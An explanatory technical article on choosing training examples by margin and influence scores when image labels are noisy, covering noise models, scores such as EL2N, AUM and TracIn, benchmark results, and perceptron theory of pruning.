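# Selecting training examples by their distance from the decision boundary when labels are noisy

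## What do margin, decision boundary and label noise mean?

Data pruning removes examples from a training set, before or during training, according to some score. Many pruning methods score an example by how badly a model does on it and keep the examples with the worst results. The reasoning is that a thousandth clear photograph of a cat adds little, whereas a picture that could pass for a cat or a dog helps the model place the boundary between the two classes. But a model also does badly on a clear photograph of a cat labeled "dog", so when the training data contains wrong labels, known as label noise, a rule that keeps hard examples may keep the errors too. Most of the research is on image classification, and the vocabulary comes from that field.

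### Scores, probabilities and the decision boundary

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and computes one number for each class. These numbers are the scores, or logits, and the classifier picks the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores for K classes are z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

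Probabilities computed this way are positive and add up to one. They are only estimates, and a model can assign a probability of 99% to the wrong class.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. With only two classes, both have probability one half there. A trained model's boundary depends on its training data and may differ from the true boundary, where the two classes are actually equally likely. In *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) write η(x) for the true probability that input x belongs to class 1, and measure how far x is from the true boundary as |η(x) − 1/2|. Because η can't be observed in practice, pruning methods use the model's boundary and rely on it being close to the true one.

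The *signed margin* is the model's score for the assigned label minus its highest score for any other label. It is positive when the assigned label has the top score and negative when another label scores higher. Some papers reverse the sign. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) does so to get a number that increases as the label looks more suspect. With two classes, the signed margin equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the softmax probability of the assigned label.

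*Boundary distance* is how far an input lies from the decision boundary, whatever its label. In a two-class problem it is the absolute value of the signed margin. For a linear model, this value differs from geometric distance only by a constant factor. For a deep network the factor varies from input to input, so the value is a rougher guide to distance.

*Confidence* is the probability p that the model gives to the assigned label. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, so the examples with the lowest confidence are those with the highest loss.

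The signed margin and the confidence depend on the label, but the boundary distance does not. If a photograph's label is swapped in a two-class problem while the model stays fixed, the signed margin changes sign and the confidence goes from p to 1 − p, but the boundary distance does not change. A rule that selects by boundary distance alone therefore cannot detect a wrong label.

With two classes, confidence and signed margin rank examples in the same order. With more classes, the rankings can differ. For instance, one example might have a probability of 0.40 for its assigned label and 0.35 and 0.25 for the other two classes, while a second has 0.45 for its assigned label and 0.54 and 0.01 for the others. The second has higher confidence but a lower signed margin (−0.18, compared with +0.13 for the first).

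### What pruning is for

In the usual experiment, as Freese and Theunissen (2026) describe it in *Data Pruning*, researchers rank the training examples by a score, remove some in that order, and retrain the model on the rest to measure its performance on test data. A *coreset* is a small subset chosen to stand in for the whole training set. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, define the ideal coreset as the subset, within a given size limit, that yields the model with the lowest expected loss on new data. Checking every subset is infeasible, so methods use scores instead. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Loss Values*, write a similar objective for data with noisy labels, but their formula uses the true labels, which practitioners don't have.

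Static pruning chooses the training subset once, before training starts. Dynamic pruning picks a new subset during training, typically at each epoch (one pass through the data). A mislabeled example in a static subset stays there for the whole run, while a dynamic method can drop it later.

The *share kept* is the fraction of the data left after pruning. Papers often report a "pruning ratio" or a symbol α instead, and the meanings of these vary between papers. Moser and colleagues use α for the fraction removed, while Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) use it for the fraction kept in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*. An α of 0.25 therefore leaves three quarters of the data under the first definition and one quarter under the second.

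Pruning a training set can reduce training time, memory and energy use, and help with storage limits on small devices, according to Moser and colleagues. Some datasets contain many redundant examples. With clean labels, Freese and Theunissen could remove roughly 90% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 40% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with negligible loss of accuracy. Removing the same fractions at random did nearly as well, trailing by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and less on MNIST.

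The argument that pruning saves time looks weaker once the time spent choosing the subset is counted. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared selection methods at eight time budgets on each of two image datasets. In all sixteen comparisons, the best method was a simple one: class-balanced random sampling, drawing a fresh random subset each epoch, or training on all the data for fewer epochs. The more elaborate methods must train a model and scan the full dataset before they can discard anything, and keeping a smaller subset does not shorten that scan. On ImageNet, with about 18 GPU-hours for selection and training together, training on all the data reached 66.17% accuracy, random sampling 65.83%, and Herding, which matches the average of the full dataset, 64.12%. This seems to me a serious problem for pruning as a way to save time on a single run.

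 It matters less to someone who trains many models on the same subset, since the selection cost then spreads over all of them.

The other reason to prune is to remove wrong labels. Liu and Han added no label noise, so their results are not evidence about this use of pruning. Networks tend to memorise wrong labels, and Pickler and colleagues note that dropping suspected errors can help even when the detection is imperfect, because the harm from wrong labels often outweighs the value of the extra data. Pruning to remove errors starts with the hardest examples, whereas pruning to remove redundancy starts with the easiest.

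### How labels go wrong

The *noise rate* is the fraction of examples whose assigned label is not their true class. It does not show which examples are mislabeled, which matters a great deal for pruning. Researchers describe the pattern of errors with a transition matrix, whose entries give the probability that an example of true class i gets label j.

Under *uniform noise*, which papers usually call symmetric, the chance of a wrong label is the same for every input. If the noise rate is ε and there are K classes, an example keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε and gets each wrong label with probability ε/(K − 1). With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, it keeps the correct label 60% of the time and gets each of the nine wrong labels about 4.4% of the time. A clear photo of a ship is as likely to get a wrong label as a blurred one. Experimenters like uniform noise because they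 can add it to a clean dataset and know exactly which labels they changed.

In *class-dependent noise*, or asymmetric noise, the errors depend on the true class, so a truck may be mislabeled as an automobile but never as a frog. In the simplest version, every error in a class goes to one other class. At the same 40% noise rate, 60% of the class then has the right label and 40% has a single wrong one, so the top two labels are much closer in frequency than when errors are spread evenly over the other classes. Clear trucks are still mislabeled as often as ambiguous ones.

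*Boundary-concentrated noise* drops that last assumption, so errors become more likely as an input gets closer to the true boundary. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, formalise this for two classes with flip probabilities that rise as η approaches one half from either side. They consider it a reasonable model of human annotation, since people make more mistakes on harder cases. Zhang and colleagues use a looser condition. Within a band around the boundary the flip probability can take any value, and outside the band it must stay under a ceiling that shrinks as the true class becomes clearer. For inputs more likely to belong to class 1, the ceiling is c₁(1 − η)^(1 + c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. With both constants set to 1, at most 9% of class-1 labels can flip where η is 0.7, and at most 1% where η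 is 0.9.

If noise flips both classes with the same probability f(x), below one half, then the probability of seeing label 1 on input x, minus one half, equals (1 − 2f(x)) × (η(x) − 1/2). This has the same sign as η(x) − 1/2, and Menon and colleagues prove that in this setting a method which learns the best classifier for the noisy data, given enough of it, also learns the best one for clean data. But noise moves the probability of label 1 closer to one half, so each label carries less information. Where η is 0.9 and f is 0.1, label 1 still appears 82% of the time. Where η is 0.55 and f is 0.4, it appears 51% of the time, so any single label there is almost random.

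### Noise made by real annotators

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose official labels could be used to check the new ones. CIFAR-10N has three human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A single worker's labels are wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduces this to 9.03%. The "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, so its 40.21% noise rate overstates how often people err. CIFAR-100N has one human label per image, chosen from 100 finer classes, and 40.20% of its labels are wrong.

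Trucks and automobiles were mislabeled as each other in roughly 25–30% of cases, much more often than other pairs. Wei and colleagues also split the images of each true class into five groups by visual features, and found that the pattern of errors differed between groups far more than chance would explain. So the errors depend on the image as well as the class. This is consistent with noise concentrated near the decision boundary, although the test did not measure distance from the boundary. The dependence on the image can also affect accuracy. Ordinary training on the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels gave accuracy 9.00 points lower than training on artificial errors with the same class-to-class rates, though the gap on CIFAR-100N was only 1.20 points.

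Some of these "errors" are debatable. Several CIFAR-100 images show a man holding a flatfish. Their official label is "flatfish", but annotators tended to choose "man". If a pruning method keeps such an image with the label "man", that counts as an error under the benchmark, but it is hardly as harmful as confusing a ship with a frog.

Two larger datasets take their labels from the web. *WebVision Database* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduces WebVision, which contains about 2.4 million images that Google and Flickr returned for queries on 1,000 concepts, each labelled with its query. Three people checked each image in a sample of 200,000. None of them judged the label correct for about 20% of the images, and at least two did for 66%, which puts the noise rate between about a fifth and a third. *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues,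 2015) introduces Clothing-1M, which contains a million shop photographs in 14 classes, labelled using keywords in the sellers' text. Of those labels, 61.54% are correct.

Xiao and colleagues divide the label noise in the clothing data into "confusing" noise, where the picture is ambiguous, as with knitwear and sweaters, and "pure random" noise, where the text has nothing to do with the picture. They also note that data-cleaning methods had trouble telling informative hard examples from harmful mislabelled ones.

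### Four examples

Four imaginary examples from a two-class problem illustrate the difficulty. The same model scores all four, and each probability is the one it gives to the assigned label.

| Example | Position | Label | Probability of assigned label | Signed margin | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | far from the boundary | correct | 0.99 | +4.60 | 4.60 |
| B | near the boundary | correct | 0.55 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
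| C | far from the boundary | wrong | 0.02 | −3.89 | 3.89 |
| D | near the boundary | wrong | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

Xiao and colleagues' pure random noise tends to produce examples like C, while D is closer to their confusing kind. A and C have similar boundary distances, since that measure ignores the label, but their signed margins differ by 8.49. B and D are much harder to separate because their boundary distances are identical and their signed margins differ by only 0.40. Retraining the model from a different random start could easily reverse their order, because Horváth and colleagues report that briefly trained models with different starting points rank correct examples near the boundary very differently.

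Suppose the budget allows for two of the four examples. Keeping the two with the lowest confidence gives C and D, both mislabeled. Keeping the two nearest the boundary gives B and D, one correctly labeled and one mislabeled. Dropping the two with the lowest confidence leaves A and B, both correctly labeled, but only because B's confidence happened to be just above one half. A correctly labeled example near the boundary could just as easily have had a confidence of 0.45, and the same rule might then have dropped it and kept D. A is safe to keep but may teach the model little beyond what it learns from similar examples, and C should be dropped. This leaves the question of which of the four a pruning rule should keep, and whether any score can keep B without also keeping D.

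## How are examples scored by margin and by influence?

A pruning score can measure how badly a model does on a training example, or estimate how much the model would change without it. For a network trained with cross-entropy loss, the two are nearly the same, because the size of the error on an example largely determines how strongly that example affects the weights. A more elaborate score therefore often puts the four examples A to D in the same order as a simple one, with the mislabelled C at the hard end.

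The signed margin is a good score to start with because it takes the least compute. It requires one trained model and one pass over the data, with no gradients, and that pass also gives the confidence and the loss.

### From gradients to errors: GraNd and EL2N

The gradient of the loss on an example lists the slope of that loss with respect to each weight in the network. Training moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) asked how much one training example can affect the loss on any other example during a single step. Below, g_j is the gradient from training example j, g* is the gradient from the other example, and η is the step size.

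1. One step on all N training examples moves the weights by −η(g_1 + … + g_N).
2. If the step is small, the loss on the other example changes by the dot product of g* with that movement, which is −η(g*·g_1 + … + g*·g_N).
3. Leaving out example j removes one term, η g*·g_j. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the removal alters the change in loss by at most η‖g*‖ × ‖g_j‖.

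The factor η‖g*‖ is the same whichever training example one leaves out, so only ‖g_j‖ remains to rank by. Averaged over training runs, this length is the GraNd score (for gradient norm):

GraNd(x, y) = E‖∇ loss(x, y)‖,

where E stands for the average over random starting weights and random orderings of the data. Paul and colleagues used ten runs, and found that gradient lengths from a single run early in training did not give a useful ranking.

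The argument covers one step from fixed weights and treats training as continuous in time. An example with a short gradient can't matter much at that step, but one with a long gradient may still matter little, because its gradient may be perpendicular to g* or cancel against others, as Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The bound also limits the size of the effect but not its sign, which is a more serious gap when labels are wrong. The example with a long gradient may be the one that most lowers the loss on other images or the one that most raises it. C has a long gradient, and it pushes the weights towards labelling clear members of one class as the other.

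Computing a separate gradient over millions of weights for every example is slow. EL2N (for error L2 norm) is a shortcut. By the chain rule, the gradient from an example is a sum over the K classes,

g = (p_1 − y_1)ψ_1 + … + (p_K − y_K)ψ_K,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, y_k is 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others, and ψ_k is the gradient of the model's score for class k. Suppose that the vectors ψ_k are perpendicular to one another, and that they all have the same length, across classes and across examples. Then by Pythagoras the length of g is that common length multiplied by

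‖p − y‖ = √((p_1 − y_1)² + … + (p_K − y_K)²).

EL2N is the average of ‖p − y‖ over runs. It ranges from 0, when every run gives the labeled class probability 1, to √2, when every run gives a single wrong class probability 1.

Earlier work that Paul and colleagues cite gives some support to the assumption about perpendicular gradients, as it found the average ψ_k nearly perpendicular between classes throughout training. The assumption of equal length is harder to defend because it requires every image to produce internal features of about the same size. Still, the approximation seemed to hold after a few epochs, and EL2N gave a somewhat better signal for pruning than GraNd. Computing EL2N requires only predictions, but training ten networks for 20 epochs each takes 200 epochs in total, as many as one full training run in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

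### Scores that follow an example through training

GraNd and EL2N score an example using the network at a single point in training, while forgetting scores and the area under the margin use the network's predictions on that example over many epochs.

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count *forgetting events*, in which the network misclassifies an example that it classified correctly at the previous check. They check an example only when it appears in the current batch, because checking the whole dataset after each weight update would take too much computation. This gives a lower bound on the true count. An example that the network never classifies correctly gets a score of infinity. Counting adds almost no computation, because training already produces the predictions, but it does require a training run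 on the full dataset. On CIFAR-10 the ranking was reasonably good after 25 of 200 epochs and very stable after 75. Rankings from a small network also transferred to a larger one. A WideResNet, which took eight hours to train, performed nearly as well without the 30% of examples that were least forgotten in a two-hour ResNet-18 run.

A forgetting event occurs when an example's signed margin goes from positive to negative. An example whose margin keeps crossing zero must spend much of training near the model's boundary, so the number of forgetting events partly measures distance from the boundary. Examples that stay on the wrong side throughout training are assigned an infinite count. Toneva and colleagues also found that examples forgotten more often tend to have more negative margins when they are forgotten, with a rank correlation of −0.74 between the number of forgetting events and the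 average margin at those events.

The *area under the margin*, or AUM, averages the signed margin over T epochs:

AUM(x, y) = (1/T) × Σ_t [z_y(t) − max_{k≠y} z_k(t)],

where z_k(t) is the score for class k at epoch t. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, designed it to find errors. Take a bird with the label "dog". Its own gradient pushes the network towards "dog", while the other bird pictures push towards "bird", and for most of training the other birds win. The average keeps a record of that contest even if the network eventually memorises the wrong label. To limit memorisation, they stop before the first drop in the learning rate, which is roughly halfway through normal training.

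To set a cutoff for suspicious AUMs, Pleiss and colleagues give a random sample of the training images a label that belongs to no real class and measure their AUMs. The sampled images can't be judged in the same run, so they train a second network with a different sample. Two half-length runs take about as much compute as one ordinary run. Pleiss and colleagues discard the examples with the lowest AUM. Papers on pruning often use the same score but keep those examples, since hard examples also have low AUMs.

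### Influence functions, TracIn and self-influence

GraNd bounds the effect of an example on one step. The influence function estimates its effect on the final model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it from robust statistics. Suppose the weights θ minimise the average loss over n training examples, and give one example z a little extra weight ε. The minimum then shifts by some amount Δ. At the old minimum the average gradient is zero, so at the new one the extra pull from z must balance the curvature of the average loss:

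ε∇L(z) + HΔ ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n. The removal therefore changes the loss on another example z′ by about

(1/n) × ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

*Self-influence* is the influence of an example on its own loss, where z′ = z. Leaving out the constant factor 1/n, it is ∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), and it estimates how much the loss on z would rise if z were removed from the training set. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to z. Self-influence is high when the model fits an example mainly because it trained on that example, with little help from the others. This is true of mislabelled images and also of correctly labelled images of a rare kind.

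For two-class logistic regression with input x, self-influence becomes (1 − p)² × xᵀH⁻¹x, where p is again the confidence. The factor (1 − p)² is the squared error. The other factor depends on the Hessian H, which is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the training set. The weight p(1 − p) is 0.2475 for an example like B or D and 0.0099 for A, so examples near the boundary contribute most of the curvature. When few such examples lie in the direction of x, the second factor is larger, and so is the influence.

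The Hessian H makes influence hard to compute. With n training examples and d weights, forming and inverting it takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations, and for a network with ten million weights it would have 10¹⁴ entries. Practical methods estimate the product of H⁻¹ with a vector without writing out H. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) compares two of these methods. LiSSA refines an estimate step by step, often over thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC approximates the curvature layer by layer with much smaller matrices.

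The theory also assumes that the weights are at the unique minimum of a strictly convex loss. Deep networks have no such minimum, and training usually stops early, so H may not be positive definite. The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a small constant to the diagonal of H. Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining and found a close match for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86, but that network had only 2,616 weights. Zhu and Cangelosi review later studies that found discrepancies between influence estimates and retraining in neural networks.

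TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training process. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an ideal quantity: whenever training uses z, record how much the loss on z′ falls, then add up these falls. If each step uses one example, the contributions of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on z′. For a small step, the fall is about η∇L(z′)·∇L(z), the same dot product as in the derivation of GraNd. Replaying every step would be impractical, so they use k saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

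TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i ∇L_i(z)·∇L_i(z′),

where L_i is the loss at checkpoint i. This takes one gradient per example per checkpoint, and on CIFAR-10 they reduced the cost by using the last layer only. The choice of checkpoints matters. Late ones add little, because the loss has flattened and the gradients are small.

TracIn and the influence function can give duplicates very different scores. If a dataset holds two copies of a picture, removing one changes almost nothing, so the influence function gives each copy a score near zero, while TracIn gives both credit. The influence function might therefore be better for pruning redundant examples, but the pruning rule may well discard both copies because they get the same low score.

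### What self-influence reduces to

At a single checkpoint, TracIn's self-influence is η∇L(z)·∇L(z), which is η times the square of the gradient length that GraNd averages. The influence function gives the same result, up to a constant, when the identity matrix replaces the Hessian.

Now count the weights of the last layer only. That layer takes a vector of features h, which the rest of the network has computed, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the class scores. It is a linear softmax classifier, and Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, works out the gradient for that case. The gradient with respect to row k of W is (p_k − y_k)h, with squared length (p_k − y_k)²‖h‖². Summing over the rows gives

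‖∇L(z)‖² = ‖p − y‖² × ‖h‖².

If we drop the Hessian and count only the last layer, self-influence is the squared error norm times the squared feature norm. If all feature vectors had the same length, ranking by self-influence would match ranking by the error norm in EL2N. EL2N needs the assumption of perpendicular gradients for the whole network, and this assumption holds exactly in the last layer because each class has its own row of weights.

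In two-class logistic regression, dropping the Hessian changes the formula for an example's influence on itself from (1 − p)² × xᵀH⁻¹x to (1 − p)² × xᵀx, leaving the error factor (1 − p)² unchanged. Dropping it matters more for the influence of one example on another. When Koh and Liang removed the Hessian in a task of telling 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, because pixel values are never negative, though many of the harmful images actually shared the test image's label.

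### The four examples under each score

The table gives the scores of A to D at one checkpoint. With two classes, the error vector has two entries of size 1 − p, so EL2N from a single model is √2(1 − p). The last column assumes features of length 1 and a step size of 1.

| Example | Label | Confidence | Signed margin | Loss | EL2N | Last-layer self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.99 | +4.60 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.0002 |
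| B | correct | 0.55 | +0.20 | 0.60 | 0.636 | 0.405 |
| C | wrong | 0.02 | −3.89 | 3.91 | 1.386 | 1.921 |
| D | wrong | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.778 | 0.605 |

Under the assumptions that lead to EL2N, GraNd is a constant multiple of the EL2N column.

All the columns rank the examples C, D, B, A from hardest to easiest. In a two-class problem at one checkpoint, the scores always give the same order, because the signed margin rises with the confidence, while the loss and the error norm fall as the confidence rises. Sorting by any of these scores therefore selects the same examples.

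Hard-example selection and confidence filtering therefore use the same ranking but discard opposite ends. To remove a quarter of the data, hard-example selection drops A and confidence filtering drops C. The choice between margin, loss and EL2N doesn't affect whether a method collects label errors in this setting. D ranks just above B in difficulty under all three scores, so a rule that keeps the hardest examples can't keep B without also keeping C and D. Only boundary distance gives a different order (B and D tied, then C, then A), because it ignores the label.

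### Why the scores disagree in practice

With more than two classes, EL2N and the signed margin also depend on how the model spreads the remaining probability. In the previous section's three-class examples, E has probability 0.40 for the assigned label, then 0.35 and 0.25, and F has 0.45, then 0.54 and 0.01. E is harder by loss (0.92 against 0.80), but F is harder by EL2N (0.77 against 0.74) and by signed margin. For a given probability on the assigned label, EL2N is higher when the rest is concentrated on one wrong class. EL2N and the margin can still disagree. In a problem with twenty classes, an image with probability 0.05 for every class is easier than F by signed margin (0) but harder by EL2N (0.97).

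Averaging over epochs separates the scores even with two classes. Suppose B and D had the following histories, where the last epoch matches the table above.

| Example | Confidence over five epochs | Forgetting events | AUM | EL2N at the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.52, 0.55 | 0 | −0.23 | 0.636 |
| D | 0.60, 0.48, 0.58, 0.52, 0.45 | 2 | +0.11 | 0.778 |

AUM ranks B as the harder example because the network learned it slowly. The forgetting score and the final EL2N rank D as harder. In this invented case only AUM gets the labels backwards, but with other training histories the other two scores could just as easily do so.

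Timing matters for the same reason. A large network can eventually fit a wrong label, and once it gives C's wrong label a confidence of 0.99, C's EL2N is 0.014, the same as A's. Examples that score highest early in training may therefore have low scores at the end.

Averaging over runs has a similar effect. An image with confidence 0.5 in both of two runs has an average EL2N of 0.71 and an average loss of 0.69. An image with confidence 0.9 in one run and 0.2 in the other has a lower average EL2N, 0.64, but a higher average loss, 0.86, because the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Squaring the error norm can also change an averaged ranking. Paul and colleagues define EL2N without the square, while Kirsch includes it.

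GraNd and self-influence also depend on the features. In the last-layer formula, B overtakes D once its feature vector is more than 1.22 times as long as D's. A would need a feature vector 55 times as long, so feature length is much less likely to change the ranking of easy examples than of those in the middle. When the Hessian is included, the direction of the feature vector also matters.

### Choosing a subset as a whole

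The scores above are computed for each example separately, so two nearly identical hard images both rank high, although the second adds little to the first. Gradient-matching methods choose the examples in a subset jointly. CRAIG and GradMatch, which Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025) describe in *Coresets from Trajectories*, look for a subset S and weights γ_i so that the sum of the weighted gradients γ_i g_i over S is close to the sum of g_j over all the data. Unlike GraNd, these methods take the gradient's direction into account. They do not protect against wrong labels by themselves, since mislabelled examples contribute to the gradient that the subset has to match.

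Selection time for both methods grows with the square of the class size, so Liu and Han left them out of their ImageNet tests. On Tiny ImageNet, CRAIG and GradMatch had average ranks of 10.6 and 9.6 among eleven methods, while random selection had 3.6. Their average ranks improved to about 7 when a small vision transformer replaced the ResNet-18.

Nagaraj and colleagues propose a way to use direction that takes less compute. They record the loss on each training example at successive checkpoints and correlate its changes with the average changes on held-out examples of the same class. An example scores high if its loss falls when the held-out loss falls. The method requires no gradients, only a held-out set that represents the true distribution, and it favours typical examples over hard ones. Their subsets matched or came within 1% of the strongest competing methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

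### Pruning with clean labels, 2018 to 2026

These scores became popular because they worked well on standard datasets, whose labels are mostly correct. Toneva and colleagues removed the least-forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10 and got test accuracy comparable to training on the full dataset. When they removed 35%, accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing examples at random lowered accuracy at much smaller fractions.

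Paul and colleagues computed EL2N a few epochs into training, averaged it over ten runs and kept the highest-scoring examples. A ResNet-18 trained on the highest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 did slightly better than one trained on all of it. On CIFAR-100 they could remove about a quarter of the examples, which their paper describes in one place as causing no loss in accuracy and in another as causing a 1% drop. Scores from a single network worked less well than the averages.

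Even on clean data, the very hardest examples were not the best ones to keep. In experiments that kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset left out the roughly 500 examples with the highest scores, and it left out more when a tenth of the labels were randomised.

The original 2021 paper also claimed, more surprisingly, that GraNd could identify the important examples at initialisation, before any training. Kirsch tried to reproduce this with an updated version of the original code and with a new implementation, and GraNd at initialisation did not beat random pruning in either. His last-layer algebra suggests why. An untrained network gives every class a probability of roughly 1/K, so the error norm is about the same for every image (0.95 with ten classes) and the gradient length depends mainly on the length of the input. On CIFAR-10, gradient length and input length did correlate strongly.

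A bug in Flax, the software library the team had used, caused the original result. When a user asked for the checkpoint at step 0, the code treated the zero as if no step had been given and loaded the latest checkpoint. The scores "at initialisation" therefore came from trained networks. The library's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues didn't know of it and had not rerun the experiments. They withdrew the claim in a corrected version in March 2023. The results for EL2N, and for GraNd computed after some training, remained valid, and Kirsch reproduced the EL2N result at epoch 20.

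Other bugs also affected these comparisons. Liu and Han found nine errors in DeepCore, a widely used library of selection methods. One reversed a comparison inside Herding and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.9 points when 10% of the data was kept. Another silently discarded the example weights that CRAIG and GradMatch rely on. Rankings of methods in papers that used the original library deserve some caution.

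More recent work confirms the early results for CIFAR-10 but shows that they were narrow. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares ten earlier approaches with a new one, DUAL. The DUAL score multiplies an example's average difficulty, 1 − p, by the standard deviation of p over a window of epochs, then averages over windows. DUAL then draws the subset at random, with probabilities that shift towards easier examples as the share kept gets smaller. The table shows some of the test accuracies in percent.

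| Dataset (accuracy with all data) | Selection | 70% kept | 50% kept | 30% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (95.3) | Random | 94.4 | 93.2 | 90.5 | 83.7 |
| | EL2N | 95.4 | 95.2 | 91.6 | 38.7 |
| | DUAL with sampling | 95.5 | 95.2 | 93.0 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (78.9) | Random | 75.2 | 71.7 | 64.9 | 45.1 |
| | EL2N | 77.1 | 69.0 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| | DUAL with sampling | 77.9 | 74.7 | 69.3 | 54.5 |
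| ImageNet (73.1) | Random | 72.2 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 52.3 |
| | EL2N | 72.2 | 67.2 | 48.8 | 12.9 |
| | DUAL with sampling | 73.3 | 72.3 | 69.4 | 60.0 |

Half of CIFAR-10 is enough for EL2N, as Paul and colleagues reported. On ImageNet, however, EL2N never beats random selection at any of these shares, and at 10% kept it is far worse than random selection on all three datasets. Paul and colleagues had already seen accuracy drop sharply at extreme pruning, and suspected that the hardest examples alone leave whole groups of ordinary images unrepresented. Cho and colleagues' results support that explanation. When they applied the sampling step to EL2N at 10% kept on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 87.0%, within 0.1 points of their own method. Most of the gain at small shares seems to come from including easy examples again, and little from the choice of score.

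Results from 2026 are much the same. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) gives reference figures for pruning with full labels that are identical to the rounded DUAL results. In Liu and Han's benchmark, the forgetting score often ranked first when half or more of the data remained, but most methods were close together at those sizes. With 5% of CIFAR-10 kept, their version of EL2N, which used scores from the first epoch, reached 14.98% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets reached 55.52%. With scores from epoch 20, it was still 26 to 30 points behind random selection. Liu and Han had timings for 54 combinations of method, dataset and share kept. All 54 took longer than random selection, 34 were also less accurate, and 9 were more accurate by over one point.

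Very small subsets tend to work best when drawn from the easiest examples. In experiments on ImageNet and two of its subsets, *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) ranked examples by AUM, discarded some fraction of the hardest, and sampled from the rest. With ten images per class, discarding as much as 90% tended to work best. With fifty images per class, the best fraction to discard was between 50% and 70%.

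## When does theory favour examples near the boundary?

With clean labels, training on the hardest examples worked well when half of CIFAR-10 was kept and badly when only a tenth was. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) derived a similar reversal in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, using a model simple enough to solve. Every label in their model is correct, which is the most favourable condition for selecting boundary examples. Later theory allows incorrect labels, and whether it favours boundary examples depends on how the labels go wrong.

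### A perceptron that learns from another perceptron

A perceptron is a linear classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its N inputs. In the model of Sorscher and colleagues, a teacher perceptron with a fixed weight vector T labels P random inputs x with the sign of T·x. The inputs are Gaussian with unit variance in every direction. A student perceptron has to recover T from the labelled examples.

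1. Train a probe student briefly on all P examples, which gives weights J.
2. Compute the signed margin y(J·x) of each example, where y is its label, +1 or −1.
3. Keep the share f with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student to completion on what remains.

The student and the teacher disagree only on inputs that fall between their two boundaries, so the student's test error is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by 180°. At 90°, the student does no better than guessing. The replica method, a technique from statistical physics, gives this error when the number of examples P and the dimension N are both very large and the ratio P/N stays fixed.

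The derivation ranks examples by their distance from the boundary, |J·x|, and ignores the label. The recipe uses the label, and this difference matters once labels can be wrong. The two rankings agree as long as the probe agrees with every label. A "hard" example in this theory is therefore one like B in the earlier table, correct and close to the boundary, and the model includes no examples like C.

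Suppose first that the probe points in exactly the teacher's direction. With random selection, the error is inversely proportional to the number of examples kept per dimension. Keeping the hardest examples does much better than random selection when the initial dataset is large, but worse when it is small. In that case, keeping the easiest examples is best.

The scarce case is easy to check with a cruder learner than theirs, one that averages the vectors yx over the n examples kept. Along T, this average equals the mean boundary distance μ of those examples. In all other directions it contains only noise, with squared length N/n. The cosine between the learned direction and T is therefore

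μ / √(μ² + N/n).

When n = N examples, one per dimension, are chosen from a pool of 2N, training on the half farthest from the boundary gives a test error of 21%. A random half gives 29%, and the nearest half gives 40%. The mean distances from the boundary are 1.27, 0.80 and 0.32 respectively. An input close to the boundary has almost no component along T, so its label gives little information about T's direction.

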